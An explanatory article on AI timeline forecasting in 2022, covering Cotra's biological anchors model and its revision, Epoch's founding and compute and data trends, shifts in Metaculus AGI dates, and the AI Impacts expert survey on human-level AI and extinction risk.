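# AI forecasting in 2022: Epoch's founding, the fall in predicted AGI dates, and the XPT tournament

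## How AI timelines were forecast at the start of 2022, and the founding of Epoch

In 2022, several groups of researchers and forecasters published probabilities for when very capable AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Most of those who revised a previous estimate moved it to an earlier date, nearly always before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November.

The forecasts are not all about the same event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broadly human-level ability, and each forecaster sets a different test for it. Transformative AI (TAI) means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined this more precisely in an interview with the podcast AXRP as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead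 of about twenty-five. A timeline is a set of probabilities, by date, for the arrival of AGI or TAI. Its median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

### Surveys, forecasting sites and models

In January 2022, one source for AI timelines was a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers' median answer for when AI would outperform humans at all tasks was 2062, as quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *AI Timelines* (2021) that slightly different questions, which only a minority of respondents saw, produced much later dates. He also suspected that the researchers were not thinking very hard about the matter.

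Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter probabilities on thousands of questions, publishes an aggregate of its users' forecasts called the community prediction. In February 2022, the median predicted date for AGI was 2052. Metaculus users had a strong record on questions that had resolved, but nobody could check their accuracy on events decades away. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, the people with the best accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments, because most tournament questions resolved within a year or so.

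Finally, some forecasts used explicit models, several of them from Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" ignored the technology almost entirely and treated AI research as a run of failed trials. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n failures. This would have given AI a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so Davidson used more general versions with a lower starting probability, and varied what counts as a trial (a year, say, or a researcher-year). Karnofsky reports his central estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

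### The biological anchors model

Cotra's model was the most debated. She posted it in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, with a warning that it did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. It forecasts when TAI will arrive by estimating how much training compute TAI would need and when somebody could afford that much. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.

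Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The central figure, 10¹⁵, assumes about 10¹⁵ synapses that each fire roughly once a second, with each firing equivalent to about one operation. Engineers usually build less efficient things than evolution does (cameras are still worse than eyes on several measures), but a transformative model would not need every ability that a brain has. On balance, Cotra estimated that the model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ operations a second. At about ten operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), it would have 10¹⁵ parameters, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

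Cotra estimated training compute from model size using scaling laws, the relationships researchers had found between a network's size and the data it needs. Her estimate was roughly 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by the "effective horizon length", loosely the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. That is one second for playing a slot machine, but it might be years for founding a company. Cotra did not know which length was right for TAI, so she used three ranges: one to a thousand seconds, a thousand to a million, and a million to a billion. In a later guide to the model, Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, put the centre of the middle range at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which corresponds to a horizon of about 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours.

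Three further anchors skipped some of these steps. The "lifetime" anchor multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a human upbringing, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-3 had used. Since GPT-3 was plainly not transformative, Cotra raised this anchor's median to about 10²⁸. The "evolution" anchor adds up the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that the average animal was a nematode worm, and comes to 10⁴¹. The "genome" anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and comes to about 10³³. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three horizon-based anchors, 10% each on the evolution and genome anchors, and 5% on the lifetime anchor. She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

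The other half of the model estimates when a developer could afford to train TAI. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If both halving times are two and a half years, there are eight halvings of each kind by 2040, and the cost of the run falls to 10¹⁶ ÷ 2¹⁶ dollars, or about $150 billion. The budget has grown to about $180 billion by then, so if TAI needs 10³³ FLOP, it becomes affordable around 2040.

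Across the full weighted range of compute requirements, the model gave about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She told AXRP that the estimate of required compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should still be very uncertain after reading the report.

The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065 when Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling by a factor of ten and altered the rates of progress. He was nervous that four of the six anchors, including some very odd ones, gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the Metaculus date and not far from that of the researchers' survey. Metaculus users could have read Cotra's report, but the survey's respondents could not, because Grace and colleagues questioned them before it existed.

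### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can't infer how much AGI will need from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, comparing computation seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

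Yudkowsky also pointed to a failed forecast from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted strong AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed close to when Moravec predicted, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", the half-joking rule that strong AI is always thirty years away, which a 2020 forecast of 2050 fits exactly. He expected strong AI sooner than that, by some route that would make Cotra's calculations irrelevant.

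Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the model was better read as a soft upper bound. He argued that by the time anyone can afford the brute-force route to TAI, somebody will have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so a new method would bring the date forward without making the calculation useless. On Platt's law, he noted that his own median was forty years away and that several people he knew had read the same report and estimated fifteen or less. He conceded that nothing in the report would change the mind of anyone who held short timelines for unrelated reasons.

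A bound of this kind holds only if the brute-force route would work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender for TAI. Since then, Karnofsky has looked right about the method and Yudkowsky about the date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and no new paradigm has displaced deep learning, but that a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

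Most of the error came from underestimating the growth of effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it). Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but a 2025 review by John Crox found 10.7-fold growth. Algorithms had been improving by about 200% a year, compared with the 30% assumed in the model. Cotra had based her rate mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every sixteen months. She then lowered the rate because she expected progress on a broader task to be harder. She had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's later version of the model, it gave an AGI date of 2030.

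### The founding of Epoch

Crox took those measured rates from Epoch, which did not exist when Cotra wrote. In 2020 she knew of only two papers that tried to quantify algorithmic progress, and a year later Karnofsky was still complaining that no field of experts was devoted to forecasting TAI.

Epoch (now Epoch AI) grew out of a side project. While working on a doctorate, Jaime Sevilla found that discussions of AI progress included few numbers. As he recalls in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), he and Pablo Villalobos began listing important machine-learning papers, recording each model's size and the resources used to train it. In 2021, they and Juan Felipe Cerón released what Sevilla believed to be the largest public dataset of parameter counts and asked for volunteers to extend it. Open Philanthropy then invited Sevilla to help with its own forecasting models and gave him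 some money for the side projects, as he explains in Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*.

The volunteers founded Epoch in April 2022 and introduced it publicly on 27 June in *Announcing Epoch*. The seven founders were Sevilla (director), Tamay Besiroglu (associate director), Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Anson Ho and Edu Roldán. Open Philanthropy awarded Epoch $1.96 million that June, according to its grant record, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, acted as fiscal sponsor and provided operational support. By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time posts.

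The people and groups forecasting AI timelines were closely connected. Open Philanthropy had produced the best-known timeline models and was now funding Epoch, which would measure the models' inputs. Davidson advised Epoch, and Besiroglu had once led strategy at Metaculus. But Epoch published its data, so outsiders could check its work.

### First results on compute and data

Epoch's founders published their best-known result in February 2022, before the organisation existed. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It used two methods: multiplying the speed of the hardware by the time it ran, and multiplying the number of operations needed to process one item of data by the number of items processed. For some systems they used both methods, and the estimates agreed.

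Before 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, about in line with Moore's law, so most of the growth came from better chips. From around 2010 it doubled about every six months, which is fourfold a year and about 1,000-fold in five years. The very largest models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, formed a separate, slower trend. Their training compute doubled about every ten months, which is about 2.3-fold a year and 64-fold in five years.

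Earlier estimates had differed widely. An OpenAI analysis of 15 systems found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while a later one found more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples and to fitting one trend where there were two. Their own division was also uncertain, because they chose the large-scale group by intuition, justified it afterwards with a statistical threshold, and had only 16 models in it for their main estimate. The slower trend among large-scale models has not lasted. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027, after which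 growth could slow.

In the spring of 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla result showed that developers were using too little text for the size of their models. Late that year, in *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked how long the supply of text would last. Their current estimates come from a June 2024 revision. They estimated the stock of text by multiplying about 250 billion indexed web pages by 7,000 bytes of text per page and dividing by four bytes per token (a token is a word or part of one). After accounting for uncertainty in each number, they got about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then adjusted this down to exclude low-quality text and up because developers can train on the same text several times, which gave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens.

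The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, one-fortieth of the stock of public text written by people, and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a fortyfold increase takes a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore give 2028 as the median year in which developers use up the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032. They thought that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning might keep progress going after that.

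### Comparing models with judgments

In early 2023 Epoch AI published a review of existing AI timelines that separated those based on an explicit model from those based on someone's judgment. Staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and each judgment by how well calibrated they thought the forecaster was.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
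|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of insights still needed | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| All models, weighted | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |
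| All judgments, weighted | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

The five judgments included the Metaculus community prediction, a revised forecast from Cotra and one from the forecasting team Samotsvety. Their medians ran from 2039 to 2060, all earlier than the combined median of the models. Part of the 44-year gap may come from how the reviewers combined the forecasts. They averaged the models' probabilities directly but used the geometric mean of odds for the judgments, and they warned that the choice of method affected the result even more than the weights did. The models' average also doesn't reflect much agreement, since most of its 27% probability by 2050 comes from biological anchors alone.

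The larger division was between "inside-view" models, which extrapolate the known inputs to AI, and "outside-view" models, which use base rates and assign a lot of probability to dates centuries away. Epoch AI thought the judges were probably taking an inside view based on recent progress in machine learning. It suggested treating the models roughly as a starting point and the judgments as what people believe after considering everything else. It also urged extra caution about the combined timelines because the forecasts did not share a definition of AGI or TAI. It described the weights as only a rough guide to how much the team trusted each forecast. Its staff disagreed on the main question, with some giving the two kinds of model equal weight and others trusting the inside view more.

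## April to August 2022: earlier dates on Metaculus and from Ajeya Cotra

Two of the judgments in Epoch AI's review came from forecasters who had moved to much earlier dates during 2022. On Metaculus, the median date for one version of AGI fell by about ten years in April alone. In August, Cotra moved her median for TAI from 2050 to 2040. AI companies announced several striking models just before and between these two changes.

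### Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers who had trained more than 400 models concluded that, for the same increase in compute, model size and text should each grow by a little over three times. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about as much compute as their earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

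In early April, Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Given a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, PaLM solved 58% of the primary-school maths problems in a test set. An earlier system had reached 55%, but only after special training on such problems. On about a quarter of the tasks in BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, increasing the model's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters raised scores by more than the smaller models' results had suggested.

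In May, DeepMind followed with Gato, a single network that performed 604 tasks, including captioning images, chatting, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It was small (1.2 billion parameters) and had learned mostly by imitating specialised systems. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of the tasks. Its breadth was new, but specialised systems were better at most of the tasks.

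### What Metaculus asked

Metaculus had two main questions about the arrival of AGI. The easier one, which opened in January 2020, asks when somebody will publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. One system must be able to:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
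- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified" enough that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or name the objects in the game while playing it. A typical college-educated person could easily do everything on the list.

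Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the strict question, opened in August 2020. Only some humans could meet its criteria. The Longterm Wiki quotes its requirement that the system pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, average 90% across the 57 subjects of the MMLU (with at least 75% in each), and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

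### How the dates moved

The weak question's median had swung widely before 2022. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it was 2050 in early 2020, dropped to 2032 later that year and climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. In spring 2022 it fell from 2042 to 2036, as Chris Leong reported on 12 April in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). A week later it was about 2033. The strict question's median moved less, from 2052 in February to 2045 on 20 April. A reply that day to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave the 2045 figure and put the weak question's median at 2032, with a quarter of the probability before 2026 and a quarter after 2044. By 31 October the median was 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strict one.

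The Metaculus dates kept falling, and by March 2023 the weak date was a little over two years away and the strict date about ten, according to Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). There has been no clear trend since early 2025. The weak median was December 2026 in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the strict median was April 2030 in February 2025. By March 2026, the strict median had slipped to September 2032. In the latest Metaculus figures, from the second half of 2026, the weak median is September 2027 (with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029) and the strict median is November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036).

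Those dates barely moved while AI was improving faster than most people had forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against AI progress over the preceding 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had predicted slower progress than occurred. The dates may have changed so little because Metaculus users are now mostly forecasting when somebody will run and pass these particular tests, including the one with the model car.

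The answers are also inconsistent. Metaculus users expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the strict version of general AI. Christopher King pointed out a similar inconsistency in 2023. Medians from separate questions need not add up exactly, and only 357 people have answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the one on weakly general AI.

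### Whether the new models caused the fall

Leong expected that recent papers explained the April drop. The timing fits Chinchilla and PaLM but not Gato, which DeepMind released in May.

The economist Basil Halperin noted under Leong's post that the number of forecasters had also risen, from 284 to 354 in a month. The drop could mean that existing forecasters had changed their minds, or that people with shorter timelines had joined. If the community prediction were a simple median, and all 70 newcomers chose earlier dates than everyone already there, the new median would sit at about the 38th percentile of the old forecasts. Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, so the real effect could be larger. Halperin thought both explanations were informative, but only the first involves forecasters learning something from a paper.

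Scott Alexander suspected a social cause. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the new models did not seem to him bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, yet the forecasters had cut the remaining time from about twenty years to about ten. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had posted at the start of April that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new about timelines, but it alarmed a lot of readers. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people move because others have moved, though he didn't know whether this was enough to shift the forecasts. Some people did move for this reason. *Updating my AI timelines* gives the shortening of almost everyone else's timelines as one reason to do the same, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

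The pseudonymous writer Gwern observed in a comment on Leong's 2023 post that the strict question's date had drifted later throughout 2021, then turned sharply earlier around December, before any of the spring's models came out. He could not think of a cause. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to fix the month, since some forecasts from early 2022 gave later dates than those from late 2021, and suggested that early work on getting models to reason step by step might have contributed. Trend lines through these dates are unreliable. One reader in the same thread fitted a line to the whole series and got October 2025 for the arrival of AGI, but got 31 October 2023 when he used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards.

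The best evidence that a model changed somebody's mind comes from David Johnston, who moved his forecast on the weak question from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. The community forecast had been 2042 when his was 2034. In a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), he explained that his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game-playing in one system. If nobody did, the question could stay open for years after the abilities existed. Gato combined the two, which mostly removed his doubt. That is a good reason to change a Metaculus forecast, but it has little to do with when AI will be able to do all human work. Ryan Carey had pointed out in April that the weak question requires one system that does four nearly solved tasks, and that such a system could not automate every job.

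### Could Yudkowsky say he had foreseen it?

Yudkowsky ridiculed Metaculus on Twitter for how far its forecast moved in response to Gato. His complaint rests on a sound principle, that forecasters who can predict which way the next news will push them should already have moved. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky was implying a strong forecasting record without having one that anybody could check. Jotto999 had originally written "claimed", but changed it to "implied" after Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster with short timelines, called it an unfair exaggeration.

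Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about Gato. He thought Metaculus users should have already reacted to the components DeepMind combined to make it, which researchers had published earlier. He also thought that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over either of them.

The discussion then turned to Yudkowsky's old debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how AI would develop. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on timelines and on whether general methods would beat specialised engineering. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly on another central claim, that a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had been tiny when it released GPT-2. Ten months later,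 Zack Davis counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Davis had warned earlier that judging an old debate in this way is no substitute for a track record, because it is easy to decide afterwards that events were less surprising on one's own view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did have one forecast on record that others could check, quoted in Gaensbauer's thread. Yudkowsky gave an AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by a factor of about two, the ratio of 16% to 8%. Christiano had said that such a result might raise his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

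### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Some forecasts of AI progress could already be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had commissioned paid forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 2022. He published the results in July 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters had predicted 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Both records came from the spring's models. Chinchilla set the MMLU record, and a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text set the MATH record. On a third benchmark, which measured resistance to adversarial images (pictures altered to fool a classifier), progress was slower than the forecasters had expected.

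### Cotra's revision

Cotra cited this evidence when she posted a two-year update to her timelines in August 2022. She now gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

She expressed the change for 2036 as a likelihood ratio, which is the new odds divided by the old:

(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.538 / 0.176 = 3.05

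In other words, what she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio is only 1.5.

Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research, because the resulting systems would quickly help build AI that could do the rest. If human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up their field tenfold would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

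This made training with long horizons, the most expensive kind in the 2020 model, look less necessary. Cotra had chosen a median horizon of several hours mainly because she thought TAI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had since seen little sign that training a model to do this was getting cheap. But a model that only had to speed up AI research might not need to learn so efficiently. There is a huge amount of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is never recorded. A model could also make progress by trying many small changes to architectures and training methods.

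Cotra then added an anchor for "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, while the geometric midpoint of her old short-horizon range was about 32 seconds, so the new anchor's compute estimate is about a thirtieth of the old short-horizon one.

Another reason was investment feedback. The 2020 model had only extended the trends in hardware, algorithms and spending. If AI products make money, companies will put more into research, and AI systems may do some of that research themselves, so progress should be faster than the old trends suggest. Tom Davidson later built this kind of feedback into his version of the model, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

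Finally, Cotra had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used, big companies paid about 40% of the rental price she had assumed, and developers used their chips about 1.5 times as efficiently as she had assumed. Together, these raise her estimate of computation per dollar by a factor of 9.4. In her 2020 model, the amount of effective compute developers can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the correction is equivalent to roughly two and a half years of progress.

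Cotra also gave some weight, though less, to the benchmark results and to the fact that deep learning had not stalled. She was unsure how much the benchmarks should count and thought she might be underreacting to them.

Cotra also saw two reasons for later dates. Her report had assumed that the data a model needs grows with the 0.8 power of its size, so a model a hundred times larger would need forty times as much data, but under Chinchilla's scaling it needs a hundred times as much. She was also somewhat surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models. When a reader asked for examples, four months before ChatGPT came out, she suggested assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. Overall, she thought the reasons for shortening her timelines were a lot stronger.

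Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgment in both directions. A large change to her forecast would make her earlier report look worse, which gave her a reason to change it too little. But most of her friends had short timelines, and she had heard constant criticism for being too slow and almost none for being too fast.

### Objections to the revision

Several readers noticed an odd year-to-year pattern in Cotra's numbers. She had also given about 10% by 2026 in the post, which leaves 5% for the next four years and 20% for the six after that. The chance is then 3.75% a year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She defended the later slowdown by arguing that spending on training was growing quickly because it had started from a low level, and that companies could not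 keep multiplying it once they were spending tens of billions of dollars. One critic accepted this but replied that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come right around 2040, and that the curve should be smoother if she was unsure of the date.

Another commenter attacked Cotra's main reason, arguing that a tenfold speed-up from automating researchers' work assumes that labour is what limits AI research, when even small experiments are often short of compute. The commenter cited Cotra's own evidence that the records on MATH and MMLU came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a huge amount of computation. Without the humans, the commenter wrote, "the computers still only go as far as they go." This is a serious objection to the size of the speed-up, but a weaker one to the idea that automation would help at all. The commenter allowed that labour limits work on better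 hardware and specialised training algorithms.

Cotra's use of Chinchilla puzzled some readers, since developers could still train models the old way and a more efficient method could hardly cause a delay. She started with a model the size of a brain and asked how much data it would need, and Chinchilla raised that number. Someone who started from a target level of performance would instead conclude that reaching it now took less compute. Starting from performance seems better suited to forecasting, because nobody has to build a model with as many parameters as the 2020 report assumed. One reader added that brains may be larger than they need to be, since an animal cannot easily get more data without living longer.

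### How the revision has fared

In the comments, a reader raised an issue that turned out to matter more than any of these. The reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that algorithms doubled in efficiency only every two and a half years, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch reportedly had newer data suggesting about one year. Her list of reasons did not directly correct that rate, which turned out to be the 2020 model's largest error. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 review, explains why the image-recognition study she relied on made progress look too slow. Measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and it is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Alexander also cites Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges.

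Hardware has also improved faster than she assumed. She kept her assumption that the computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, but Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the doubling time for AI chips has been 1.7 years. Most of the gain has come in bursts, as buyers switch to a new generation of chips.

Cotra's move towards short horizons is harder to judge. Alexander considers the shortest anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds but are not yet AGI. He relies on the evaluation group METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete. Cotra's horizon is slightly different because it concerns feedback during training, and a model trained on short horizons might still manage long tasks. Alexander also points out that effective compute is growing so fast that the choice of anchor makes little difference to the predicted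 date.

Alexander describes current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, which puts Cotra's 2040 towards the late end. She has since revised her forecast again, giving dates in a later comment that imply about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032 of AI that makes AI research ten times faster. The 2020 model gave TAI about 5% by 2028 and around 10% by 2032. These numbers are only roughly comparable, because the newer milestone is easier than TAI and the old model estimated when somebody could afford to train TAI, which may be some years before anybody does.

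## August to November 2022: the researcher survey, Samotsvety's forecasts and the Future Fund's prize

AI researchers revised their forecasts much less in 2022 than Cotra or the Metaculus users did. That summer the research group AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, with almost identical questions. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun emailed about 4,300 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They got 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. The researchers responded between 12 June and 3 August, after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato but before ChatGPT.

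### Dates for human-level AI

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents gave probabilities for set years, and others gave years for set probabilities. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2059, only two years earlier than the 2061 date from 2016. The wait fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were time that had passed since 2016. By comparison, the median on the strict Metaculus question moved by twelve years between February and October 2022.

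The answer also depends heavily on the wording. The 2016 survey had a second version of the question, which followed questions about particular jobs and asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2138, 77 years later than the date for HLMI. This makes little sense, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents, who had built computer-vision programs or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in those terms, made up an answer on the spot. The gap widened in 2022. AI Impacts later put that year's date for full automation of labour at 2164, 26 years later than in the 2016 survey, while the HLMI date moved two years earlier.

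### Extremely bad outcomes

AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean had risen from 9% to 14%. 48% of respondents gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it zero.

AI Impacts put two new questions to different random subsets of respondents, both about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% when the cause was future AI advances, and 10% when it was human inability to control future AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that this was either noise between the subsets or the representativeness heuristic, in which a more detailed story seems more probable.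 Noise now looks like the weaker explanation, because the larger 2023 survey produced the same two medians.

The survey's response rate was 17%, and people who worry about AI might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts could not rule this out, but in 2023 it checked whether senior researchers differed. Those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Among those who took part, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

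### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans or writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded these in 2023, with some help from judges. The 2016 respondents had done well, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median date and six later. The 2022 respondents did badly. Nine milestones arrived earlier than their median date and none arrived on time or late, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% confidence intervals. (Alexander's two tables disagree about two further milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a 3D scene from video. Counting those would make eleven.)

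Three of the nine had happened before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this to happen in 2027. They predicted 2025 for simple Python programming and for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes, both of which AI had managed in 2021. Perhaps they assumed nobody would ask about something already done, so they concluded that they had misread the question.

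That excuse doesn't apply to the five milestones that ChatGPT met when it came out, nearly four months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. For example, they predicted 2027 for answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert, and 2032 for giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer. The error is arguably larger still, because in the 2023 survey, which had nearly identical questions, a task is feasible once a leading lab could build a system for it within a year. By that definition, all five were already feasible while the 2022 survey was open.

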